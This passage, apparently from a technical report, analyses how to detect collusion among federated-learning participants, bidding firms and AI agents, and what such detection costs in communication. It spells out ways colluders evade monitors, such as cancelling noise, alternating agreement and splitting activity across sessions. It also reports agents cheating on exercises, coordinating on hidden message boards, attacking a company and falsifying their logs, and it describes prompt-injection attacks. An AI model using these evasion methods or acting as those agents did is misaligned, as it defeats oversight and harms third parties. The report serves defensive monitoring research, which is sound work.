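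Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, demonstrated the attack on a system with ten honest participants, who each held images of one handwritten digit. Two sybils trained on images of 1s labelled as 7s, and the finished model classified 96 per cent of 1s as 7s. With one sybil, it classified 36 per cent that way.

Their defence, FoolsGold, relies on the sybils' common goal. The server adds up each participant's updates over all rounds, because single updates are noisy, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of totals, optionally giving more weight to the parts of the model that most affect its output. Each participant's initial weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other participant. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, replaces each weight w with log(w/(1 − w)) + 0.5, and limits the result to between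 0 and 1. It then multiplies each participant's update by its final weight.

An honest participant may resemble the sybils by accident, particularly if it holds data on the digit under attack. FoolsGold therefore includes a step called pardoning. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95, one honest participant has a similarity of 0.7 to both, and another honest participant resembles nobody. The sybils start with a weight of 0.05 and end with 0. Without pardoning, the first honest participant would start at 0.3 and also end at 0. Pardoning multiplies its similarity to the sybils by 0.7/0.95, the ratio of its highest similarity to theirs. This lowers the similarity to 0.52 and raises the final weight to 0.44.

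FoolsGold stopped the attack even with 990 sybils against ten honest participants. Multi-Krum, an earlier defence, removes the updates that lie farthest from the others. In these experiments it removed honest participants' updates because they differed more from one another than the sybils' updates did. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes a general division in which defences against faulty participants treat similarity as a sign of honesty, while defences against sybils treat it as a possible sign of collusion.

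FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, who resembles no other participant. In one such test, it also penalised an honest participant for apparent collusion. Computation is another limitation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of participants, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out. A thousand participants form 499,500 pairs.

Two sybils can also disguise their similarity if one adds a random vector to its update and the other subtracts the same vector. The noise cancels in the server's average, so the poisoning keeps its full effect. If the noise vector has the same length as the poisoned update and is at right angles to it, the cosine similarity of the two messages is 0. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's output. The attack failed once they used less than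 10 per cent of the parameters, but at 1 per cent honest participants began to look like colluders too. Fung and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows the method and has enough sybils can still succeed by sending poisoned updates only when the sybils' similarity is low.

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested FoolsGold on patient records divided among ten simulated hospitals. It stopped sybils that resembled one another but not sybils whose updates had been varied individually. They left out importance weighting, the part of FoolsGold that counters added noise, so the full method might have done better.

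### Common causes

Honest nodes often behave alike because they share inputs, tasks or a model. Suppose 40 per cent of requests are clearly acceptable, 40 per cent are clearly unacceptable and 20 per cent are borderline. Two honest nodes decide the clear cases correctly and the borderline cases independently at random. Each approves half of the requests, and they agree on 90 per cent. A monitor that used 50 per cent as its baseline, the agreement rate if all their decisions were independent, would flag every honest pair. If two colluders also agree on every borderline request, overall agreement rises only from 90 to 100 per cent, but agreement on the borderline requests rises from 50 to 100 per cent.

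In general, if C stands for everything the nodes have in common, their covariance has two parts:

Cov(X₁, X₂) = average of Cov(X₁, X₂ given C) + Cov(average of X₁ given C, average of X₂ given C).

The first part is the covariance that remains among cases with the same C, and the second part comes from the common causes. If approval is coded as +1 and refusal as −1, the honest agents have a covariance of 0.8, all of it in the second part. Collusion adds 0.2 to the first part. A detector should therefore test the first part, which requires knowing C.

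For AI agents, C includes the task, the documents each agent has read and the language model it runs on. Two copies of one model may give the same answer to a borderline request because they are the same model, and no description of the request can account for that agreement. The monitor would have to measure how much honest copies of the model agree on similar tasks, then test for a departure from that level.

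One unusual agent affects every pair it belongs to, which further complicates tests on pairs. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a statistical analysis of a real incident, cites QAP partialling, a technique from social network research. It correlates two tables of relations, such as who agrees with whom and who writes to whom, while controlling for a third, such as who works on the same task. The analyst shuffles the agents' names many times and repeats the calculation each time to find out how large a correlation could arise by chance.

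A relation between agents may not be collusion even if it has no innocent common cause. Rose and colleagues define collusion as coordination that requires direct or indirect communication and leaves agents outside the group worse off. A correlation between two agents' decisions does not show that either condition is met.

### Testing for bid rigging

Economists face the problem of common causes when they look for cartels. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, studied auctions for road maintenance contracts, in which firms submit sealed bids and the lowest bid wins. Competing firms' bids rise and fall together from contract to contract, because a long road costs every firm more than a short one. But if the firms compete, what remains of their bids after an economist accounts for all publicly observable costs should be independent.

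The data cover 495 contracts for seal coating, which adds a layer of oil and crushed rock to a road, in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota between 1994 and 1998. The regressions use 450 bids on 138 contracts for which an engineer had estimated the cost. Bajari and Ye first regressed each bid, as a share of this estimate, on observable features of the firm and its rivals:

- the firm's distance from the site
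- how much of its capacity was already in use
- how much of its earlier work had been in the same state
- the distance of its nearest rival
- the largest share of free capacity among its rivals.

The regression also included a separate constant for each contract and for each of the 11 largest firms. The results made economic sense. In the basic version, for example, a firm at full capacity bid higher than an idle one, by about 17 per cent of the estimate.

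They then applied Fisher's test to the residuals, the parts of the bids that the regression did not explain, for the 23 pairs of large firms that had met in at least four auctions. Four pairs failed at the 5 per cent level, where chance would produce about one.

| Firms | Auctions in common | Correlation of residuals | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | −0.74 | −3.3 |
| 2 and 4 | 67 | −0.52 | −4.7 |
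| 5 and 14 | 10 | −0.70 | −2.3 |
| 6 and 7 | 7 | −0.79 | −2.1 |

Bajari and Ye concentrated on firms 2 and 4 because the other three pairs had seldom met and, according to people in the industry, worked in different parts of the market. That reasoning is debatable for the pair of firms 1 and 2, whose owners had been punished for rigging bids together in the 1980s.

The results depended on which common causes the regression included. The first version left out experience in the state, and many pairs of firms failed the test. Bajari and Ye described the pattern to contractors, who immediately pointed out that familiarity with state regulations matters. Other omitted causes could have similar effects. If two firms always used the same subcontractor's quote, for example, their residuals would be positively correlated even if they had no agreement.

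The regression itself may also cause some of the negative correlation. A separate constant for each contract forces the residuals on that contract to add up to zero, so if one is high, the others must be lower. If k independent firms with equally variable errors bid on a contract, the correlation between any two residuals is −1/(k − 1), or −0.5 with three bidders. Contracts in the sample averaged about 3.3 bids. Zero is therefore the wrong benchmark, and the z of −4.7 for firms 2 and 4 probably overstates the evidence. The effect varies by pair, though, since firms 2 and 5 had a correlation of only −0.15 over 76 auctions.

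A second test was whether different firms respond in the same way to distance and capacity, as they should under competition. Firms 2 and 5 were the only pair to fail. Bajari and Ye therefore compared three explanations: competition, a cartel of firms 2 and 4, and a cartel of firms 2 and 5. For each, they calculated the profit margins implied by the bids and compared them with those two experienced contractors considered normal. The contractors put the median margin at 5 per cent and expected only one in a hundred to exceed 15 per cent.

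One margin in ten would have exceeded 34 per cent under the first cartel explanation and 58 per cent under the second. Under competition the figure was 24 per cent, still far above the contractors' range but closer to it. The calculated probability of competition was close to 1. However, both contractors ran firms among the 11 largest in the market, so the result depends partly on what members of the suspected industry said about its profits. Bajari and Ye do not regard the result as definitive proof.

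### Colluders who become less alike

All four correlations in the table are negative, and no pair of firms had a significantly positive one. A test only for unusually similar bids would have flagged no pair. Bajari and Ye could not think of a cost that would rise for firm 2 whenever it fell for firm 4, but they note that phony bidding could produce this pattern. If the two firms took turns winning, one would bid high whenever the other bid low.

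AI agents could also divide roles so that their reviews look independent. For instance, one could object to a request whenever the other supports it. In the approval example, two agents with r = −0.5 still each approve half of all requests, but they agree on only a third. To detect both kinds of coordination over 100 requests, the centre can raise an alarm at 63 or more matches or at 37 or fewer. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 1.2 per cent and a recall of about 81 per cent for r = 0.5 or r = −0.5. The earlier test, which raised an alarm only for too many matches, had a recall of 86 per cent.

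Colluders can defeat a two-sided test by mixing excessive agreement with excessive disagreement. If two agents agree on every request from one supplier and disagree on every request from another, and the suppliers send equal numbers of requests, overall agreement is 50 per cent. The monitor will detect the collusion only if it examines each supplier's requests separately.

Colluders can also leave the correlations between them unchanged. Bajari and Ye describe a cartel that includes every firm in the market, in which each firm submits 1.1 times the bid it would make under competition. The bids remain independent once the firms' costs are taken into account, so the cartel passes both of Bajari and Ye's tests while every contract costs 10 per cent more. The collusion changes only each firm's marginal distribution, so an investigator would have to examine the level of the prices.

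## What each approach loses, costs and can detect

The cartel and Ann and Ben's pact appear in different parts of the data. If a node or the centre discards the part that contains the anomaly, no later calculation can recover it. We can use information theory to measure how much each approach discards and compare all three in the same units.

### The data-processing inequality

The *divergence* between two hypotheses is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when there is an anomaly. For Ann and Ben, with logarithms to base 2, it is

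D = 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53 bits per motion.

The divergences of independent motions add up, so twenty motions supply about 10.6 bits. By the *data-processing inequality*, no calculation on the data can increase the divergence. If a node computes a message M from its data x, then

D(M) ≤ D(x).

The two sides are equal if the message preserves the likelihood ratio, as the sum of local log-likelihood ratios does for independent nodes.

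The centre's verdict is also a calculation on the data, so the inequality limits recall R and the false-alarm rate F:

R log₂(R/F) + (1 − R) log₂((1 − R)/(1 − F)) ≤ D(x)

Le Gouic and Wigger, in *Independence Testing under Zero-Rate Communication*, use this argument to find the limits of tests that can receive only a few bits. A recall of 95 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent requires about 6.0 bits, so the auditor needs at least 12 motions to detect a pact like Ann and Ben's at those rates. (Wald's sequential test needed about 13 on average, which is close to the limit.)

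The inequality applies to the centre's own calculations as well as the nodes' messages. A correlation coefficient stays the same if every reading at one node rises by 2°C, so a centre that computes only correlations loses all evidence of the rise, even if it received the raw data.

However, the inequality applies only to the best possible test. A centre with little training data may overfit if it receives full activation vectors, and so may do better with a few scores.

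### How much a sign or an alarm keeps

For weak anomalies, a convenient measure is *Fisher information*, the sensitivity of the data to a small change in some quantity θ. Hadar and Shayevitz (2018), in *Distributed Estimation of Gaussian Correlations*, give the standard definition:

I(θ) = average of (∂ log f(x | θ) / ∂θ)²

Here f(x | θ) is the probability density of the data x for a given θ. The information I is high if a slight change in θ makes the observed data much more or less probable. With n independent readings, a small departure of θ from zero stands out by about θ√(nI) standard deviations. If a message keeps only half the information, twice as many readings are therefore needed to make the same departure stand out equally well.

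Suppose a node's readings are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and an anomaly shifts their mean from 0 to μ. For a reading x, the derivative of the log-density with respect to μ is x − μ. The average of its square is 1, so each full reading carries one unit of Fisher information about the shift.

Now suppose the node sends only the sign of each reading. The chance of a plus is ½ when μ = 0, and it rises with μ at a rate equal to the height of the bell curve at its centre, 1/√(2π). For a yes-or-no message with probability p, Fisher information is the square of this rate divided by p(1 − p):

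I = (1/2π) / (1/4) = 2/π ≈ 0.64

The sign of each reading keeps 64 per cent of the information, so the centre needs about 1.6 times as many signs to match full readings. For example, with a shift of 0.3, 100 readings and a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, recall is about 75 per cent from full readings and about 52 per cent from signs.

The calculation for a correlation is similar. When the correlation ρ between two nodes is near zero, the derivative of the log-density of a pair of readings is x₁x₂. The average of its square is again 1. If both nodes send signs, only agreement matters, and its probability is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, as in the approval example. This rises at a rate of 1/π near ρ = 0, so

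I = (1/π²) / (1/4) = 4/π² ≈ 0.41.

The centre therefore needs about 2.5 times as many rounds. The loss is greater than for a shift because both nodes discard the size of their readings, so the fraction of information kept is 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41.

Rare alarms preserve information about a correlation poorly. If a node raises an alarm in a fraction a of normal rounds, it keeps a share h²/(a(1 − a)) of the information about a shift, where h is the height of the bell curve at the alarm threshold. For a correlation, that share is squared because the two nodes' shares multiply. The table gives the results for effects near zero, assuming the best choice of intervals for the two-bit and three-bit messages.

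| Each node sends | Kept about a shift | Kept about a correlation | Rounds needed to test a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Three bits | 97% | 93% | 1.1 times as many |
| Two bits | 88% | 78% | 1.3 times |
| Sign | 64% | 41% | 2.5 times |
| Alarm in 5% of rounds | 22% | 5% | 20 times |
| Alarm in 1% of rounds | 7% | 0.5% | 194 times |

If two independent nodes each alarm in 1 per cent of rounds, both alarm in the same round about once in 10,000 rounds. A correlation of 0.2 between their readings raises this to between three and four times in 10,000. Over 100 rounds, the centre will usually receive no joint alarm in either case. Sending the sign of a reading takes one bit, as does sending an alarm, but a threshold that suits local verdicts works very poorly for detecting relations between nodes.

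Chamberland and Veeravalli observe that the first few bits hold most of the information useful for detection, which is consistent with the upper rows. They add that if the network can send only a fixed number of bits, one-bit nodes are best whenever the first bit carries more than half the information in a full reading. If the limit is 100 bits and a weak shift reaches every node, the signs of readings from 100 nodes are about as informative as 64 full readings, while two-bit messages from 50 nodes are about as informative as 44. This comparison assumes that the readings are independent and ignores the resources that extra nodes require.

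### Counting the bits

If four AI agents each have an activation vector of 5,120 16-bit numbers, pooling one vector from each agent takes 4 × 5,120 × 16 = 327,680 bits, or about 41 kilobytes. Pooling one 16-bit score from each agent takes 8 bytes in total, and pooling a one-bit verdict from each takes 4 bits in total.

In a data centre, 41 kilobytes is trivial. But a language model produces a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. Pooling the vectors for 1,000 tokens per agent would take about 41 megabytes per layer. The amount of data depends heavily on how often the monitor needs a vector and from how many layers.

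If the centre only wants to know how similar the vectors are, each agent can send a *sketch*, a short summary from which the centre can estimate the angle between any two vectors. One method uses random directions:

1. All the agents receive the same list of about 1,000 random directions, each a vector of 5,120 Gaussian numbers. They can generate the list from a shared seed.
2. For each direction, an agent multiplies its activations by the corresponding numbers in the list, adds up the products and sends the sign of the total.
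3. The centre counts the positions in which two agents' signs differ. For vectors at an angle θ, the expected share is θ/π, so it multiplies the observed share by π to estimate the angle.

The geometry is the same as in the approval example. For two vectors 60° apart, 1,000 signs give an estimate of the angle with a standard error of about 2.7°. Four sketches take about 500 bytes instead of 41 kilobytes and are enough to estimate all six pairwise angles.

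A thousand bits may be too few to detect collusion that changes the angle only slightly. When two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.90, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.015, so a rise to 0.92 would be hard to detect in one episode. The sketch also discards the vectors' lengths. If all activations share a large common component, each agent should subtract it before computing the signs, because the centre can't remove it afterwards.

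Relay nodes can reduce traffic further by combining messages on the way to the centre. Barbarossa and colleagues show that when every node uploads its full data through a shared radio network, the data rate available to each node falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of nodes. A histogram, which records how many nodes gave each reading, grows much more slowly than the full data. For 1,000 one-bit readings, the relays need only pass on the number of 1s, which takes at most 10 bits instead of 1,000.

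The centre can still test how much the totals vary between requests, but it needs the separate answers to identify which agents are acting together.

### Testing for correlation over a limited link

Sending only signs is a simple way to save bits, but other methods can use fewer. Information theorists have studied how few bits a test for dependence needs. They usually consider two nodes, one of which also acts as the centre, so it has its own readings in full and receives messages about the other node's.

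*Hypothesis testing with communication constraints* (Ahlswede and Csiszár, 1986) considers a remote node that can send a fixed number of bits per reading. It shows that when the probability of one kind of error is limited, the smallest achievable probability of the other falls exponentially as readings accumulate. It gives a formula for the exponent in tests of independence.

Le Gouic and Wigger consider a tighter communication limit, in which the total number of bits sent grows more slowly than the number of readings. They test whether two nodes' readings are dependent or independent. If the marginal distributions also differ between the two cases, a single bit is enough for the false-alarm rate to fall at the best possible exponential rate as readings accumulate. If only the dependence differs, the false-alarm rate falls exponentially with the number of bits sent, and extra readings cannot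 make up for sending too few bits.

In the second case, each extra bit multiplies the false-alarm rate by about 2^(−η) if the miss rate must also tend to zero. Here η, the *contraction coefficient*, is the largest share of a message's information about one node's data that can also be information about the other node's data. For Ann and Ben, η is 0.64. Sending Ann's votes uncoded gives an exponent of 0.53 per bit, so a better code saves about a sixth of the bits but needs many more motions.

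Hadar and Shayevitz describe a practical way to estimate a correlation between two nodes' readings by taking more readings and sending fewer bits. When the correlation is near zero, a pair whose first reading is x carries x² units of information about it, so extreme readings are the most useful. The first node finds the largest of its 2^k readings and sends its position, which takes k bits. The second node estimates the correlation by dividing its own reading at that position by the expected value of the first node's largest reading.

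Sending the position of the largest of 1,024 readings takes ten bits, and that reading averages about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. The resulting estimate of a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.31. Using the ten bits to send the signs of ten readings, each paired with a full reading at the second node, gives a standard error of about 0.40. Extreme readings work well when a node has many readings but can send few bits. However, if the centre receives only rare alarms from both nodes, most rounds give it little information.

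For large k, the variance of this estimate approaches (1 − ρ²)/(2k ln 2). *Communication Complexity of Estimating Correlations* (2019) shows that no scheme can match this accuracy over the full range of correlations with substantially fewer bits, even if the nodes exchange messages in both directions. Estimating a correlation to within ε takes about 1/(2ε² ln 2) bits, which is 72 bits for ε = 0.1 and 7,200 for ε = 0.01.

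Sahasranand and Tyagi (2020), in *Communication Complexity of Distributed High Dimensional Correlation Testing*, extend the problem to two nodes, one with d measurements and the other with one. The test decides whether the vector of d correlations is zero or has a length of at least τ. It takes on the order of d/τ² bits, whereas estimating all the correlations to a similar precision takes at least on the order of d²/τ². For 5,120 measurements and τ = 0.5, these expressions come to about 20,000 and 105 million, ignoring constant factors.

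Their test avoids the larger overhead by combining the d measurements with random signs into one number. The nodes then test only the correlation between this number and the other node's reading. That correlation is typically about τ/√d, or 0.007 in the example. The method doesn't identify which measurements are related. It also needs a very large number of readings, more than an operator would collect by watching four agents for an afternoon.

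### The number of pairs

A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four agents form 6 pairs and 1,200 agents form 719,400. If all the agents are honest and the centre tests each pair at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it has about a 6 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm with four agents and should expect about 7,200 false alarms with 1,200.

The centre can keep the false-alarm rate for the whole group at 1 per cent by dividing 1 per cent by the number of pairs and testing each pair at that stricter rate. The next table shows the effect on Fisher's test when the normal correlation is zero.

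| Agents | Pairs | Threshold for z | Rounds needed to detect a correlation of 0.2 half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.58 | 165 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.14 | 244 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 5.67 | 787 |

The number of rounds grows slowly because the tails of the bell curve fall off quickly. But this result depends on the bell curve being accurate far into its tails. A threshold of 5.67 corresponds to a false alarm in about one in 72 million honest pairs, and few operators could check such a rate against real data.

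Common causes produce more false alarms. Suppose honest agents have a correlation of 0.05 because they read the same news, but the centre assumes zero. Over 10,000 rounds, the average z of an honest pair is then about 5, and about a quarter of all pairs, some 180,000, exceed the threshold. Collecting more data increases the number of false alarms, because the test is detecting a real correlation that collusion did not cause.

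Communication need not grow with the number of pairs, because the centre can use each agent's message in every pair that includes that agent. If 1,200 agents each send one sign per round, the centre needs about 1,950 rounds to match the last row of the table. The messages total just under 300 kilobytes for all 719,400 pairs.

The amount of communication needed is different if the data are split by time. In *Detecting Correlations with Little Memory and Communication*, Dagan and Shamir (2018) consider several machines that each hold n complete records of all d variables, such as servers that log the whole group on different days. If exactly one pair of variables has a correlation ρ and the rest have none, finding that pair takes about d²/(nρ²) bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can do substantially better when ρ is small enough, so doubling the number of variables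 roughly quadruples the communication.

The same result covers larger groups, with d² replaced by the number of candidate groups. Larger groups matter because some patterns don't show up in any pair, such as an agent that approves exactly when two others disagree. With 1,200 agents there are about 287 million trios, so a centre can look for such patterns only if it can narrow the search.

### Measurements on real networks

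These calculations assume simple distributions. *Spatial anomaly detection in sensor networks using neighborhood information* (Bosman, Iacca and colleagues, 2017) measured how much neighbours' data helped on recordings from real sensors. Each sensor predicted its next reading and raised an alarm if the actual reading differed too much from the prediction. One version used only the sensor's own data, and the other replaced two of the local inputs with the mean and median of its neighbours' readings.

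The next table shows the results for one of their detectors, with four to six neighbours per sensor on average.

| Data set | Average correlation | Recall alone | Recall with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand St Bernard, humidity group | 0.13 | 22.9% | 25.2% |
| Grand St Bernard, temperature group | 0.19 | 13.7% | 18.1% |
| Indoor test network | 0.26 | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Intel Berkeley laboratory | 0.62 | 4.7% | 14.9% |

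In the Intel data, where readings were most strongly correlated, recall tripled and the share of alarms that were correct fell slightly, from 98.7 to 96.0 per cent. Recall improved much less elsewhere. Bosman and colleagues conclude that neighbours' data help only when readings are well correlated and that using more than five neighbours is often not worth the communication.

The gain from neighbours' readings is smaller when the local detector also checks for constant readings. Most anomalies in these data were sensors stuck at a constant value, and a rule that looked only for constant readings had a recall of 95.3 per cent in the Intel data, although more than half of its alarms were false. A detector that combined this rule with the predictions improved only from 95.5 to 96.0 per cent when it also used neighbours' readings. An operator should therefore check what a simple local rule can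 detect before adding communication between nodes.

*In-Network PCA and Anomaly Detection*, by Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, measures how much communication the subspace method can do without, using a week of traffic from the 41 links of the Abilene network. At each update, a link's monitor averages its last five readings and sets a window around that average. It sends nothing while new readings stay inside the window, and the centre assumes that the traffic still equals the average. When a reading leaves the window, the monitor sends the reading and a new average.

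A wider window reduces the number of messages but distorts the centre's covariance matrix more. Huang and colleagues derived an approximate limit on this distortion and used it to choose the width. At one setting, the monitors sent fewer than 10 per cent of the usual messages. Each update contains two numbers, so the count of numbers sent fell by at least 80 per cent rather than 90. The centre missed about 4 per cent of anomalies, and about 6 per cent of its alarms were false. This second figure is a share of alarms, which is a different measure from the false-alarm rate used elsewhere in this report.

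The test set contained 77 anomalies. Seventy were artificial, and the centralised method had already detected the other seven, so the experiment mainly measures how much accuracy is lost relative to that method by sending less data. In *Communication-Efficient Online Detection of Network-Wide Anomalies*, Huang, Nguyen and colleagues later let the operator choose how much extra error to accept and calculated the windows from that. With less than 10 per cent of the data, they guaranteed a detection error at most 4 per cent above the error with full data, and the measured error was almost the same as with full data.

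This way of saving messages works well for detecting traffic surges, which usually push readings on several links out of their windows. It is much less suited to detecting a pact like Ann and Ben's. If two nodes coordinate small changes that stay inside their windows, neither sends an update, so the centre receives no evidence of the coordination. Colluders who know the width of the windows could exploit this.

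### The three approaches side by side

The table combines these results with those of the earlier sections. The amounts of data are for four agents with one activation vector each. Correlation-based detection has no fixed message size.

| | Centralised fusion | Decision-level fusion | Correlation-based detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the nodes send | Raw data: about 41 kilobytes | Scores (8 bytes) or verdicts (4 bits) | Raw data, sketches (about 500 bytes) or one bit per node in each round |
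| What it loses | Nothing before the test; the centre may discard evidence when it reduces the data | Nothing if the nodes are independent given the hypothesis and send full log-likelihood ratios; otherwise often most of the evidence about relations | Evidence in the marginal distributions; with signs, also 59% of the information about a weak correlation |
| What it assumes | The centre knows the joint distributions or has enough data to learn them | Each node's data are informative alone, and the centre knows how reliable and how dependent the messages are | The centre knows the normal relations, including the effects of common causes |
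| What it misses | Anomalies outside the model or in the directions it discards | Anomalies that change only the relations between nodes, unless the messages preserve those relations | Anomalies that change only the marginal distributions, and group patterns that leave every pair normal if it tests only pairs |

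## Detecting collusion from AI agents' actions and messages

An AI agent's raw data are mostly text, rather than numbers like a thermometer's. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends that platforms log the messages between agents with their times and routes, the agents' actions, and whatever they read from or write to shared memory. Actions include bids, prices, votes and *tool calls* (requests to outside programs such as a search engine). An operator that runs the models itself can often also keep the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Platforms and operators can collect all these records without access to the models' activations.

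The operator can observe less when the agents belong to different companies. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) considers markets and review systems shared by several firms' agents, where the monitor has no access to other firms' models or private instructions and may receive only some of the messages. The most useful record may be missing. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, groups of two or more colluders share a private channel whose messages the monitor never receives.

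### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which the nonprofit evaluator METR conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research. Most of the agents were trying to cheat on the exercises, some of which were impossible, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the others.

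Similar boards had appeared earlier. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI's agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that in mid-June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers to a web research task. OpenAI has acknowledged that incident.

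Google DeepMind published a milder case in September. Its researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and told them not to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader and that a way to exploit it spread through the group in 27 minutes. Fourteen per cent of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited the others' work, boycotted the exercise or filed complaints. This was not covert collusion, because the researchers had provided the channels the agents used to spread the exploit.

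Simple checks would have been enough to detect the July board. Isolated agents should not exchange messages, so even one message is an anomaly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, about 4 per cent used the board, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs. Many agents wrote about the board openly in their reasoning, so somebody reading that transcript would probably have noticed. In the first few hours, when only about 50 agents had found the board, a sample of that size would have been much less likely to include one of them. Idowu and colleagues recommend random audits for another reason, which is that agents can't predict when to behave well.

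The July investigation also showed how hard it is to use such logs afterwards. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran. All the cases they found were small tests, but a detector that treats logs as raw data relies on the agents being unable to write them.

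### One reader for all the logs

A monitor that checks one agent at a time can miss harm divided among several. The simplest remedy is centralised fusion, in which one reader receives everybody's logs. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, organise the logs as a graph before a language model reads them:

1. Before the system starts, a language model studies the agents' roles and permissions and proposes lists of normal and dangerous sequences of steps. Security experts correct the lists.
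2. While the system runs, the monitor converts its logs into a graph. The points are agents and tools, and the arrows are messages and tool calls.
3. Safety classifiers check each point and each arrow, for instance for a message that tries to override an agent's instructions.
4. The monitor compares chains of arrows with the dangerous sequences. If one matches, it repeats the checks along that chain with a lower threshold. If the checks still find nothing, a person decides.

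The lower threshold in step 4 is consistent with the Bayes criterion, since a suspicious chain makes an attack more probable to begin with.

He and colleagues tried the method on two systems. The first was an email assistant whose three agents classify, summarise and answer messages. An outsider's email tricked the agents into forwarding a malicious link in one attack and revealing the user's calendar in another. The second was Microsoft's Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents. The attack there used a text file with hidden instructions to run harmful code. The monitor detected the attacks and traced the steps that led to the damage.

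This is thin evidence, because a detector with a recall of only 50 per cent would catch all three attacks one time in eight, and He and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They also list collusion among the threats that the method detects, but all of these attacks came from outside and none involved a covert agreement between agents. They say the email attacks followed the same paths through the graph as legitimate work, so the signs of an attack were largely in the content of particular messages and tool calls, which a local check could also have examined.

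*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a separate proposal despite the similar name, describes a monitor that combines several detectors. Fast rules filter the messages before a language model interprets them, and an anomaly detector looks for patterns over time, such as bursts of activity. The paper presents these components as examples, and an operator could replace any of them.

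### Several tests in one score

Ghanem's detector is closer to decision-level fusion, except that it combines the scores of several tests on the group instead of one score per agent. It computes five kinds of evidence from the agents' messages, tool calls and timing:

- the *mutual information* between an agent's output and the outcome, such as who wins a contract. This measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero if they are independent.
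- how far a statistic changes when the analyst shuffles the agents' identities
- how far the agents' wording departs from normal wording in the same context
- the regularity of the intervals between messages and actions
- the variety of tool calls and of the inputs to them.

A classifier trained on labelled cases turns these into one score. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds nearly all the scores from honest runs. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the operator needs at least 999 honest runs to set the threshold.

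Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks because honest behaviour can produce similar patterns. Ghanem assumes that the mutual information is close to zero without collusion, but in an honest auction a bid helps to determine who wins, so bids and winners are already related. Shuffling identities has a similar problem, because honest suppliers with different costs are not interchangeable. Calibration on honest runs can still keep the false-alarm rate correct, but collusion then has to stand out from the relation already present in those runs.

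Ghanem also derives a limit on any detector that uses the same records. If α is the false-alarm rate, then

recall ≤ α + √(ε/2).

Here ε is the divergence between honest and collusive behaviour, averaged over honest behaviour and measured with natural logarithms. If ε is 0.005 and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, recall cannot exceed 6 per cent. Ghanem concludes that detection is no better than chance below some rate of covert communication.

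That conclusion depends on how long the monitor can observe the agents. Divergences from independent rounds add up, so 0.005 per round becomes 1 after 200 rounds, and the limit on recall rises to about 72 per cent. To stay hidden indefinitely, colluders would have to communicate less and less, or use a code that leaves the distribution of their behaviour unchanged. They could also stay hidden by spreading their messages over many sessions if the monitor starts afresh each time. Ghanem suggests linking each agent's records across sessions to prevent this.

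Nobody yet knows how well the detector works, because the figures in the paper's results tables are placeholders, which Ghanem labels as such. Ghanem plans to test it on simulated auctions, review panels and code reviews with 4 to 16 agents. The colluders would repeatedly rewrite their secret code, keeping changes that lower the detector's score but still let them communicate. This is a more demanding test than one with a fixed code. Ghanem says that an earlier detector, *Audit the Whisper*, also relies on mutual information but was tested without tools and on a fixed family of codes.

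### Regret from joint outcomes

A monitor can check who gained from the group's decisions instead of looking for a hidden message. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this with tasks whose best solution is known or easy to compute, such as scheduling meetings, allocating software repairs and transferring hospital patients. Each agent makes its own choices, and a formula gives every agent a reward that depends on what all of them chose.

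An agent's *regret* is the extra reward it could have gained by changing only its own choice. The *coalition advantage* is the average regret of the agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. Suppose agents A and B are the suspected coalition and have regrets of 1 and 0, while C and D have regrets of 4 and 3. The coalition advantage is then 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. An operator can compute this without reading the agents' messages. For comparison, a language model (GPT-5.4) read the conversations and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

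In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared the results with runs in which all the agents shared one public channel. They repeated this with 19 language models.

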